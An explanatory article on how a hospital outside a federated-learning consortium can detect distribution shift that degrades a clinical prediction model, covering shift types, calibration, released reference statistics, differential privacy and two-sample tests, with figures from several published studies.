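# Detecting distribution shift when a federated clinical model is used at a hospital that did not help train it

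## Why a hospital outside the federation needs its own check

Federated learning trains one statistical model on the records of several hospitals without moving the records. Each hospital computes on its own patients' data and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns measurements into a prediction. Such models estimate, for instance, the risk of kidney injury after surgery or the chance that an emergency department patient has COVID-19. The hospitals that train the model together form a federation, and they can then give the model to a hospital that took no part in the training. *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models* (Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues, 2025) points out that small hospitals may have no other option, because they have too little data to train a model alone and would add almost nothing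 to a shared one.

A hospital outside the federation may have older or sicker patients than the hospitals that trained the model, or its doctors may examine patients differently. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later runs on is called distribution shift. Only some shifts make the predictions worse, and the difficulty is identifying those before they harm patients.

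### One round of training, and what comes out of it

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed for mobile phones and described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Hospitals have adopted it with little change. A coordinating server holds the current version of the model, and one round runs as follows.

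1. The server sends the current parameters to the participating hospitals. (With a large population of phones it picks a random fraction of them each time; a handful of hospitals can all take part in every round.)
2. Each hospital starts from those parameters and trains on its own records. It computes the model's error on a small batch of patients, nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for one or more passes through its data.
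3. Each hospital returns its altered parameters, and no records.
4. The server averages what it gets back, weighting each hospital by its share of the training patients. The average is the starting point of the next round.

If hospital *k* holds *n_k* of the *n* patients and returns the parameters *w_k*, the new shared model is the sum of (*n_k*/*n*) × *w_k* over all hospitals. A hospital with 8,000 patients therefore counts four times as much as one with 2,000. Every round starts all hospitals from the same copy of the model because averaging parameters can fail otherwise. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error than either network alone.

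Federated training minimises the average error over the federation's own patients. An outside hospital has a weight of zero in that average, so training does not fit the model to its patients. If the model works there, it is because those patients happen to resemble the federation's.

*A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing* (Soltan, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) reports a British study in which hospital groups in Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth jointly trained a COVID-19 screening model. A fourth group, in Bedfordshire, contributed no training data. It received the model's parameters, a cut-off above which the model flags a patient, and values to fill in for missing blood tests, but no patient records. The cut-off was the mean of the three training groups' cut-offs, each chosen so that the model caught 85% of infected patients in that group's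 test data. The fill-in values were averages of the three groups' medians.

Bedfordshire then tested the model on 1,183 of its own admissions because the study required it. A hospital that merely installs a model has no such test unless it arranges one. The neural network caught 89.7% of infected patients in Bedfordshire (95% interval 83.6% to 93.6%), so the borrowed cut-off worked there. Surprisingly, the results were worse at the training hospitals. On patients from a later wave of the pandemic, the network caught 80.8% with Oxford's own cut-off and 77.2% with Portsmouth's, both clearly below the target. Hospitals in the federation can therefore experience shift too, but they at least have their old data to compare with.

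### How patients and data can differ

Four kinds of shift matter here. They differ in what stays constant between the federation and the outside hospital.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of patients or measurements changes, but the relation between measurements and outcome stays the same. Ren, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Multi-Partner OneFlorida+ Consortium Data for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, trained models on surgical patients from three institutions in a Florida research network and tested them on patients from two others. The outside patients had a mean age of 50, compared with 56 to 61 in the training data, and 67% were women, compared with 51% to 55%. If a 50-year-old woman with given blood results and a given operation has the same risk in either place, the difference is only covariate shift. A model that learned that risk correctly will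 still predict it correctly for the outside patients, so the shift causes errors only if the training data included too few such women to learn from.

*Prevalence shift* means that the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the same outcome still look alike. In COVID-19 screening, for example, infected patients have much the same fever and blood counts at the peak of a wave as in the trough after it, but a much smaller share of patients with those findings are infected in the trough.

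With *concept shift*, patients with the same measurements have a different risk at the new hospital than at the training hospitals. Admission to intensive care after surgery, for example, depends partly on hospital policy. After a certain operation, one hospital may send every patient to intensive care while another sends the same patients to a ward. The admission rate ranged from 2% to 15% across Ren and colleagues' three training institutions, and some of that spread may well reflect policy rather than illness.

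The last kind is missing or differently measured data. Radiologists grade suspicious areas on a prostate scan with a score called PI-RADS, whose definition has changed over the years. Most of the prostate datasets that Kazlouski and colleagues collected use version 2.0, some use 1.0 or 2.1, and one mixes all three. The model can therefore receive different scores for the same prostate. A test that the outside hospital does not perform causes a similar problem, since the software may fill the blank with a typical value from elsewhere, which the model then uses as if it had been measured.

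Real hospitals rarely offer one kind at a time. The outside patients in Florida were younger, and they also had less kidney injury than the patients of two of the three training institutions: 2%, against 10% and 15%. (The third had 1%.)

An outside hospital usually has patients' measurements long before it has their outcomes, so it matters which kinds of shift appear in the measurements. Covariate shift tends to appear there, as do many changes in equipment or coding. Prevalence shift does too, since a smaller share of sick patients changes the overall mix. Pure concept shift does not, because by definition the patients' measurements look the same and only their outcomes differ. A hospital that compares only measurements can therefore miss a change that makes the predictions wrong, and can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in age.

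### AUROC and calibration

A model can be wrong in at least two ways, by ranking patients poorly or by being poorly calibrated. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Halving every predicted risk doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome.

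Prevalence shift can ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for a patient at the new hospital are the old odds multiplied by a fixed factor, which is the outcome's overall odds at the new hospital divided by its overall odds in the training data. Suppose a model is well calibrated where 15% of surgical patients develop kidney injury, and is then used at a hospital where 2% do. The factor is (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or about 0.12, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of just under 5%. Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same. But a hospital that acts on every predicted risk above 20% would be treating patients whose true risk is as low as 3%.

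AUROC can also fall when the predictions are as accurate as before, if the patients' risks are closer together and the patients are therefore harder to tell apart. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a risk of 10% and the other half 50%, and that the model predicts both risks exactly. Its AUROC is 0.74. At another hospital, half of the patients have a risk of 25% and half 35%. The model's predictions are again exactly right, but its AUROC is 0.56. One of the prostate datasets, from Türkiye, is an extreme case of a narrow range of risk, since it contains only men with a PI-RADS score of 3, the score at which doctors find it hardest to decide about a biopsy.

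Neither a drop in AUROC nor a steady AUROC at a new hospital shows whether the model's predicted risks are accurate for the patients there. The main results of the medical studies below concern how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it, not whether its predicted risks are calibrated.

### Two gaps

A model nearly always performs worse on new patients than on its training data, and part of that loss occurs even at the hospitals that trained it. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) divides the loss into two parts. The *out-of-sample gap* is the loss between the training patients and new patients at the same participating hospitals. The *participation gap* is the further loss between those new patients and patients at hospitals that took no part. (Yuan and colleagues wrote about "clients" in general,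 mostly with phones in mind.) The two gaps add up to the whole loss, and later theory, such as *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), divides it the same way.

Measuring both the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap takes a three-way split of the data. The researcher sets aside some hospitals entirely, say 20%, and then sets aside 20% of the patients at each remaining hospital. Setting aside only hospitals would combine the two gaps into one measurement. A federation that tests its model on unused records from its own members measures only the out-of-sample gap, however large the test.

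Yuan and colleagues applied this split to six tasks, none of them medical: four in image recognition and two in text prediction. The participation gap ranged from 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on the text tasks to 3.0 points on a 100-category image task. The out-of-sample gap on that image task was far larger. Accuracy fell from 99.8% on the training data to 57.2% on new data from participants, then to 54.2% on data from non-participants. With training on pooled data, the participation gap was still between 0.4 and 4.3 points. The gap comes from differences between clients, and federated training itself seems to contribute little.

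In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the participation gap depended on how clients differed, which is the more relevant finding for hospitals. When clients differed only in how often each handwritten digit occurred (prevalence shift), there was no significant gap. When each client held one person's handwriting, there was a gap, even though the digit frequencies were more even. However, the experiments measured accuracy, which is a poor guide to calibration, and prevalence shift mainly harms calibration.

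Yuan and colleagues also found that the gap tends to shrink as more clients take part. The analogy with hospitals is weakest here, because they assume that participants and non-participants are random draws from one population, which a large enough federation comes to resemble. A medical federation may have three members, and hospitals do not join at random. Those that join have research staff and good electronic records, and the outside hospital may have stayed out for the same reasons that its data differ from theirs. Even in the study's more favourable setting, non-participating clients had a longer tail of poor results than participants.

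### How large the participation gap is in medicine

The broadest evidence comes from intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 of them (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied training data. The average change in AUROC at the new hospital was −0.037 (95% interval −0.052 to −0.027). The spread matters more than the average. Changes ranged from −0.391 to +0.140, with about half of the models losing more than 0.05 and 5.5% gaining more than 0.05.

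These models were mostly not federated, because the great majority of the 84 studies used one or both of two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, which need no federation. The participation gap also appears in pooled training, so −0.037 is still a fair first guess for a federated model, but it has two limitations. Where a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues took the one that had done best on the original hospital's data, which inflates the starting AUROC and exaggerates the fall. AUROC was also the only measure, so some of the change may reflect patients who are easier or harder to tell apart, as in the example above.

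The prostate study is the most direct test of federated models, and its result is reassuring. Kazlouski and colleagues gathered 14 public datasets from 10 countries on men with suspected prostate cancer, to predict who needs a biopsy. They trained a model on all hospitals but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each hospital, a design they call leave-silo-out. The average AUROC, where 100 is perfect, was 83.9 for hospitals left out of training and 84.2 for participants. Models that each hospital trained on its own data averaged 84.0. Hospitals left out of training therefore lost about 0.3 points, a tenth of the average loss in intensive care.

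This result may not generalise. The model was a logistic regression with only eight coefficients, which gave it little ability to fit the peculiarities of particular hospitals, and much of its predictive power comes from the PI-RADS score, which already contains a radiologist's judgement. The federation was a simulation on harmonised data. Kazlouski and colleagues also excluded two datasets before the analysis, the Turkish one and a Finnish one of men under surveillance for low-risk cancer, because including them would have made no clinical sense. That decision was sound, but somebody had to look at the data to make it. An outside hospital with patients like those could install the same model without anyone checking its data first.

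Federated training may even help at outside facilities. In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) used records of sick children from primary-care facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda, training on 30 small facilities and holding out 18 others. Their model, FedMoDN, has a separate small network for each clinical variable, so a facility can skip variables it does not record. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the sick children and flags fewer healthy ones. At the 18 outside facilities, FedMoDN scored 0.80 and a conventional federated network 0.77, and both did better than a model trained on the pooled data. Trottet and colleagues suspect that the pooled model fitted the larger facilities too closely, while their averaging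 gave every facility equal weight, unlike the size-weighted version described above. They did not test this explanation separately.

The modular design helped most when data were missing. After the researchers deleted a random 70% of the remaining values from the test records, FedMoDN's lead over the conventional network grew from 4% to 22%, although they ran this experiment at the training facilities, not the outside ones. A larger caveat is that the diagnoses the models had to predict came from a decision algorithm that all the facilities use, with fixed rules such as calling diarrhoea of under 14 days acute diarrhoea. These shared rules leave little room for concept shift, the kind of shift that an outside hospital has most trouble noticing.

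The COVID-19 model performed better outside the federation, with an AUROC of 0.917 in Bedfordshire, than inside it, where the AUROC was 0.872 in Oxford and 0.876 in Portsmouth. The Florida study's results are less reassuring, and whether performance held up outside the federation depends on the outcome being predicted. The table gives AUROCs for SCAFFOLD, the federated method that Ren and colleagues judged best overall. SCAFFOLD refines federated averaging to allow for differences between the hospitals' data. The outside data cover 13,738 operations.

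| Outcome after surgery | Three training institutions | Two outside institutions (95% interval) | Cases outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care admission | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.77 (0.69–0.84) | 41 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.81 to 0.96 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 40 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.73 (0.71–0.77) | 287 |
| Death in hospital | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) | 11 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that their model generalises well, and their results for ventilation and death support this, although 11 deaths are too few for a reliable estimate. Kidney injury had by far the most cases, so its estimate is the most reliable, and the model predicted it less well outside the federation than at any of the institutions that trained it. The paper does not report calibration, so readers cannot tell whether the predicted risks were close to the actual risks in a population where kidney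 injury was much rarer than at two of the three training institutions.

They also trained a federated model built from decision trees. For kidney injury, its AUROC was no higher than SCAFFOLD's at any training institution and clearly lower at one (0.90 against 0.95). At the outside institutions, its AUROC for kidney injury was 0.82, well above SCAFFOLD's 0.73, but for intensive-care admission it was only 0.55, barely better than chance. Anyone choosing between the two models by their AUROCs at the training institutions would have picked the worse one for kidney injury at the outside institutions, and finding this out required outcome data from those outside institutions.

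## What the training hospitals release for comparison

An outside hospital with no outcome data yet can still compare its patients' measurements with those of the federation's patients. It cannot see the federation's records, so it needs *reference statistics*, which are summaries of the training data that the federation releases with the model. A simple example is the set of fill-in values that Bedfordshire received in the COVID-19 study. Bedfordshire could have compared its own median blood results with these values.

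### Checking units, codes and definitions

Before it computes any statistics, the new hospital has to check that its data fields match the ones the model expects. Otherwise a mistake in converting the data looks like a difference between its patients and those at the training hospitals.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes how a research project merged kidney patients' records from many sources, reports up to six different units for it. According to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, the factor for converting mmol/L to mg/dL is 11.312 for creatinine and 18 for glucose. A common creatinine value of 0.088 mmol/L (88 µmol/L) is therefore 1.0 mg/dL. If a hospital feeds the number 88 to a model that expects mg/dL, anyone who looks at the data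 will notice. But if its software applies the glucose factor by mistake, every patient's creatinine is 59% too high, and this patient's becomes 1.6 mg/dL, which is believable for someone with damaged kidneys. A statistical test would correctly find that the values differ from the federation's, but the hospital might wrongly conclude that its patients are sicker.

Where the unit was unknown, the DISCOVER CKD team chose the unit that best fitted the distribution of the values. That is safe when the candidate units differ by a factor of 88, but risky when the factor is smaller, because it assumes that the new patients resemble the old ones, which the comparison is meant to test. Recording the unit from the start is better. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* recommends storing every laboratory result with its name, value, unit, time point and source.

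Codes cause similar trouble, even within one institution. *Client-Centered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous EHRs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases used item number 225977 for dialysate fluid in one version and 230085 in a later one. LOINC, the standard set of codes for laboratory tests, solves only part of the problem. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) cites studies in which 6% to 19% of laboratory tests had no accurate LOINC match.

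Hospitals can also use the same codes differently. *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems* (Shi, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared diabetes patients in Kaiser Permanente's Washington and Oregon health systems. Both systems had already converted their records to the same format and coding systems, and their patients had the same mean age and nearly the same burden of other diseases. Even so, the two systems used 13% of the codes at significantly different rates, and for about a tenth of all codes the rates differed more than fivefold. HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term glucose, was missing for 42% of patients in Washington and 5% in Oregon because the Washington records leave out tests ordered at outside clinics, a gap that remapping codes cannot fill. An alarm about missing HbA1c would be justified, since a model would have less information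 about the Washington patients, but it would not show how sick they are.

Time windows and outcome definitions need the same check. Kim and colleagues' models use the first 12 hours of an intensive-care stay, and a hospital that supplied 24 hours would give them more tests per patient. If the federation defines kidney injury by a rise in creatinine and the outside hospital uses billing codes, patients with the same measurements will appear to have a different risk, and the hospital will mistake the difference in definitions for concept shift.

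### What a federation can release

The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most revealing. The outside hospital has the model, so it can compute its own patients' representations (the vectors that a neural network produces before its final prediction) and compare them with summaries of the training hospitals' representations.

| The federation releases | The outside hospital can | Differences that stay hidden |
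|---|---|---|
| Means, quantiles and missingness rates | Compare variables one at a time and catch many unit errors | Changes in how variables go together, or in parts of the range between the quantiles |
| Histograms | Test the whole distribution of each variable | Changes in how variables go together |
| Means and covariances of representations | Measure how far a patient, or the hospital's average, lies from the training data | Separate groups of patients within the training data, and anything the network ignores |
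| Cluster centres (averages of groups of similar patients) | Find the group that a new patient most resembles | The spread within each group, and groups too rare to have a centre |
| Synthetic records | Run almost any test, including training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart | Rare conditions and combinations that the generator failed to reproduce |

Two hospitals can have matching histograms even when their patients differ. Suppose that at each hospital, half of the patients are over 70 and half have poor kidney function. At one, the patients over 70 are the ones with poor kidney function, while at the other, all the patients with poor kidney function are younger. Comparing age and kidney function separately would show no difference between the hospitals. None of the releases in the table can reveal concept shift unless it includes outcomes.

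In *Federated Learning towards the unknown*, Cacciatore, Di Cosmo and colleagues trained a model on five Italian diabetes centres to predict diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and applied it to 15 others. Each training centre releases the missingness rate and 75th percentile of its variables. It also uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data, to reduce each patient's record to six numbers, and releases the average of the compressed records. An outside centre measures its distance from each training centre and averages the distances.

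The simplest of these summaries, the distance between 75th percentiles, was the most useful. Cacciatore and colleagues tested how well different pieces of information explained the variation in AUROC between 13 outside centres. The outside centre's size and its ratio of healthy to sick patients, which require no release from the federation, explained 53%. Adding the distance between 75th percentiles raised this to 71%, while adding the autoencoder distance instead raised it only to 54%. Including everything raised it to 77%. These percentages are probably too high, because the researchers chose the formula by trying variants on the same few centres. A new hospital may also lack the outcomes needed to calculate its ratio of healthy to sick patients.

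### One pooled reference or one per hospital

A federation can compute the mean and covariance of all its patients exactly, without pooling any records. (The covariance describes how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together.) Let each patient's data be a vector *x*. Hospital *k* computes its number of patients *n_k*, the sum *s_k* of their vectors, and the sum *Q_k* of the outer products *xxᵀ*, where an outer product is a table of every value in *x* multiplied by every other. Adding these up over the hospitals gives *n*, *s* and *Q*, and the pooled mean is *μ* = *s*/*n*. The covariance is the average of (*x* − *μ*)(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ over all patients. Multiplied out and summed, this expression becomes

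*Q* − *sμᵀ* − *μsᵀ* + *nμμᵀ*.

Since *s* = *nμ*, the last three terms reduce to −*nμμᵀ*. Dividing by *n* gives the pooled covariance, *Q*/*n* − *μμᵀ*.

Suppose two hospitals use different makes of scanner, and the only variable is a scan's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Scans | Mean | Standard deviation | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 40,000 | 1,625,000 |
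| Hospital B | 1,000 | 70 | 5 | 70,000 | 4,925,000 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 55 | 15.8 | 110,000 | 6,550,000 |

The pooled variance is 6,550,000/2,000 − 55², or 250, and its square root is 15.8.

An outside hospital might use a third make of scanner whose scans have an average brightness of 55. That average is exactly at the centre of the pooled reference, although it is three within-hospital standard deviations from the average of either training hospital. An ordinary scan from hospital A, with a brightness of 40, is 0.95 pooled standard deviations from the centre, so it appears more unusual than a typical scan from the outside hospital, even though the training data contain nothing like the outside scan. The same problem can happen with many variables, when Mahalanobis distance is used instead of the number of standard deviations.

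Separate references for A and B would solve this, but they give less privacy than a pooled one. For a pooled reference, the hospitals can add up their totals with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. If there are at least three hospitals, nobody learns any one hospital's figures. With only two, hospital A can subtract its own 40,000 from the pooled 110,000 to get B's total. Separate references make each hospital's mix of patients public, and each published number is based on fewer people. A compromise is to release each hospital's mean along with a single covariance, averaged over the hospitals. In the example that average is 25, so a scan at 55 would correctly be three standard deviations from the nearest mean, but the means would still be public.

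### How much a summary reveals about patients

A summary can expose a patient when it is based on few people. If a histogram shows one patient over 100 years old at a named hospital, a neighbour may know who that is. A released maximum is always some patient's actual value. Even counts are sensitive, so Yu and Weber (2020), in *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories*, set out to limit what hospitals reveal when they report only how many patients match a query. The usual remedy is to merge or blank out small cells, but those cells are often at the extremes, where the outside hospital most needs data to compare with its unusual patients.

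Releasing the covariance of patients' representations is riskier than it seems. If each representation has 512 numbers, the covariance has 131,328 distinct entries. A hospital with 100 patients would therefore release more numbers than the 51,200 in the representations themselves.

Synthetic records can also leak information about real ones. *FedEHR-Gen* (2026) measured this leakage in synthetic intensive-care records and found that a generator trained by ordinary federated averaging leaked more than one trained on pooled data. The paper's proposed method leaked less than ordinary federated averaging.

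Differential privacy gives a formal limit. A procedure *F* that releases statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one patient's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*F*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*F*(*D′*) in *S*].

With ε = 1, changing one patient's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who reads the released statistics therefore learns little about whether a particular patient is in the data or what that patient's record contains.

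Hospitals achieve this by adding random noise. To release a mean age, a hospital first caps all ages to between 0 and 100. Changing one patient can then move the mean by at most 100/*n* years. Noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 100/(*n*ε) is enough, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With ε = 1:

- A hospital of 100 patients adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 years.
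- A hospital of 10,000 patients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.014 years.

For a single mean, even the small hospital's result is usable, but privacy loss adds up over releases. Suppose a hospital publishes the means of 62 variables, as many as the Italian model uses, all on a scale of 0 to 100, and splits the same ε equally among them. The noise on each mean is then 62 times larger. Its standard deviation is 0.9 at the hospital with 10,000 patients, which is tolerable, but 88 at the hospital with 100, which makes the means useless. Gaussian noise, which meets a slightly weaker definition of privacy, grows only with about the square root of the number of releases. Small hospitals can publish much more accurate means together. If 30 hospitals of 100 patients each add their totals securely and apply the noise once, the standard deviation of the noise on a single pooled mean is about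 0.05 years.

Differential privacy protects individual patients, but it barely changes the mean that a large hospital releases, so a competitor can still infer what kind of patients the hospital treats.

### Releasing only a similarity score

Two hospitals can also compute a score for how similar their data are while revealing little else. Researchers have mostly developed such scores for choosing training partners, so they have tested whether similar hospitals gain from training together. Those tests do not show whether a finished model will work at an outside hospital.

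Elhussein and Gürsoy (2024), in *A Universal Metric of Dataset Similarity for Cross-silo Federated Learning*, give two hospitals' datasets a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1. They match the patients of one hospital to those of the other so that the total dissimilarity between matched patients is as small as possible, then scale that total to get the score. The dissimilarity between two patients has two parts. The first is the angle between their data vectors, which the hospitals compute by a secure protocol without exchanging the vectors. The second depends on how differently patients with each outcome are distributed at the two hospitals, and to calculate it the hospitals share means and covariances with added noise.

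On brain scans from three sites, the score was 0.08 between two sites with similar Philips machines, and 0.28 and 0.30 between those sites and a third with a GE machine. Across the datasets tested, joint training generally helped when the score was 0.2 or less and hurt when it was 0.3 or more. These thresholds are useful for forming a federation, but an outside hospital without outcome data could not compute the score, because part of the calculation uses outcomes.

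The privacy guarantee is weaker than Elhussein and Gürsoy state. They give ε as 0.99, but their conversion formula yields that figure only with base-10 logarithms. With the natural logarithms it calls for, ε is about 1.46. They also allow a 0.01 probability (called δ) that the limit fails, and a procedure that published each patient's record with 1% probability would meet that standard. Most seriously, they used the true mean and covariance as the starting guess that the noise procedure needs, and the guarantee doesn't cover that use. Li, Khandekar and colleagues (2026), in *NoisyFlow*, have since proposed a differentially private form of this kind of matching for biomedical data.

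Kim and colleagues use a much simpler score. One hospital trains a model and sends it to the others, each of which returns only its patients' average representation. The similarity of these averages correlated at about 0.4 with the benefit of training together. Comparing individual patients' representations, which reveals far more about them, led to worse choices of partner. They tested this on only five datasets, three from the same Boston hospital.

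Stronger encryption does not make a score more informative. In SecureKL, a method by Fuentes, Xu and Chen, in *Dataset-to-Dataset Evaluation Before (and Without) Sharing Data*, two hospitals encrypt their records and jointly train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and they decrypt only its average score. Across 12 American hospitals, the encrypted scores ranked potential partners almost as the unencrypted ones did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the correlation between the score and the change in AUROC from adding a partner's data was only −0.18. (It should be negative, since a higher score means less similar data.)

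Fuentes and colleagues also tried choosing partners only by a similar share of men and women. With one partner, this raised AUROC by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.011 for the encrypted score. With three partners, the encrypted score gave a slightly larger gain, 0.024 compared with 0.020, but the gains varied so much between hospitals that neither difference is good evidence that one method is better.

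## Testing whether the hospital as a whole differs

An outside hospital with reference statistics can test whether its patients, taken together, differ from the federation's, usually with a two-sample test. The test assumes that both groups of patients come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis) and produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. A p-value below a preset threshold, usually 0.05, triggers an alarm.

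Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use the same formulation to compare two hospitals and to compare a hospital with its own past. The null hypothesis of no difference is much less plausible for two hospitals, because their patients nearly always differ in some way. A test with enough data will therefore nearly always raise an alarm.

### The main two-sample tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the main tests on image data, and the versions here are mostly theirs.

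The simplest approach tests each variable separately. For a continuous variable such as age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the cumulative distribution *F*(*z*), the share of patients with a value of at most *z*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*_federation(*z*) − *F*_outside(*z*)|.

Suppose that 40% of 10,000 federation patients are under 50, compared with 55% of 200 patients at the outside hospital, and that the gap is no larger at any other age. Then *Z* is 0.15. With this many patients, any gap above about 0.10 is significant at the 5% level. For categories, such as the type of admission or whether a blood test is missing, the chi-squared test serves the same purpose. It compares each hospital's count *O* in each category with the count *E* it would have if the proportions were equal, and adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E*.

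Testing more variables produces more false alarms. The Italian diabetes model has 62 variables, and 62 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a variable raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/62, or 0.0008. In the age example, this increases the necessary gap from 0.10 to 0.14, and the test would still raise an alarm at the hospital.

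Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables at once, including how they go together. It needs a kernel, a function κ(*a*, *b*) that measures how similar two patients are. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. They set σ to the median distance between patients. For *m* federation patients *x* and *n* outside patients *y*, the unbiased estimate is

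MMD² = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ κ(*x_i*, *x_j*) + 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ κ(*y_i*, *y_j*) − 2/(*mn*) × Σ κ(*x_i*, *y_j*).

The first two sums run over all *i* ≠ *j*, and the last one pairs every federation patient with every outside patient. MMD² is the average similarity within the federation, plus the average similarity within the outside hospital, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If those averages are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.10. If the two groups have the same distribution, MMD² is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the patients between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled MMD² is at least as large as the real one.

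The last sum is a problem for a federation because somebody has to bring both hospitals' patient data together to compute it. But if the kernel is the dot product of two patients' vectors, MMD² is just the squared distance between the two average vectors, so the federation only has to release its average. Kim and colleagues tried the Euclidean distance between average representations, which is MMD with this kernel, as a way to choose training partners. MMD with this kernel cannot detect a change that leaves the average where it was, such as the third make of scanner in the earlier example, whose average brightness lay exactly between those of the two training hospitals.

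Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the outside hospital's patients from the federation's. The analyst labels federation patients 0 and outside patients 1, trains on half of each group, and measures accuracy on the other half. If the two groups have the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%, and a binomial test gives the p-value. With 100 held-out patients from each group, 115 correct answers out of 200 give a p-value of about 0.04. The classifier also ranks patients by how clearly they belong to the outside hospital, so staff can look at the most distinctive ones and perhaps find the cause of the difference. But high accuracy doesn't show that the patients are medically different. If one hospital prints a different label on its X-rays, a classifier could identify which group every X-ray came from using the label alone.

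*Black box shift detection* uses only the model's predictions, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the model works. The analyst runs the model on both groups and compares the predicted risks with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or the yes-or-no classifications with a chi-squared test. The method comes from work by Lipton and others on prevalence shift. If patients with the same outcome look alike in both groups, and the model flags sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones, any change in prevalence will change the overall share of patients it flags.

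Suppose a kidney-injury model flags 80% of patients who will develop the injury and 10% of those who won't. If 15% of patients develop it, as in the federation, the model flags 0.8 × 15% + 0.1 × 85%, or 20.5% of all patients. If 2% do, it flags 11.4%. A hospital with 500 patients and this lower prevalence would see about 57 flags instead of the expected 103, a difference of five standard errors. This would justify an alarm, because the predicted risks are far too high at a prevalence of 2%. However, the same drop in flags could occur at a hospital whose patients are younger and really do have a lower risk, and there the predictions may be right.

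| Test | What the federation must supply | What the outside hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Variable by variable | Histograms or category counts, with the number of patients | A p-value for each variable |
| MMD | Patient-level data or representations (only an average if the kernel is a dot product) | One p-value for all variables together |
| Classifier | Patient-level data, synthetic records, or a joint computation under encryption | Accuracy, a p-value and the most distinctive patients |
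| Black box shift detection | A histogram of the model's predictions | A p-value for the predictions |

Testing with released histograms is slightly less sensitive than testing with raw records. Histograms give the exact cumulative curve only at the bin edges, so the largest gap found there may be smaller than *Z* but never larger. For black box shift detection, the federation should build the histogram from patients outside the training data, since models tend to make more confident predictions for patients they were trained on.

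Black box shift detection needs very little from the federation, and it did best overall in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. They applied simulated changes to two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The changes included adding noise, rotating images and removing images of one class. The table gives the average share of these changes that each test detected at the 5% level, by the number of new images. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because the computation it needs grows steeply with the amount of data.

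| Test | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection (predicted probabilities) | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Pixel by pixel, with Bonferroni correction | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 15% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD on the compressed output of an untrained network | 27% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier does poorly with few images because it must learn from half of them and test on the other half. The ranking may not hold for clinical models. The image models produced ten probabilities per image, one for each class, while a typical risk model produces a single number, so changes are easier to miss. If an outside hospital's patients are older but have healthier kidneys, the two differences can cancel out and give the same histogram of risks.

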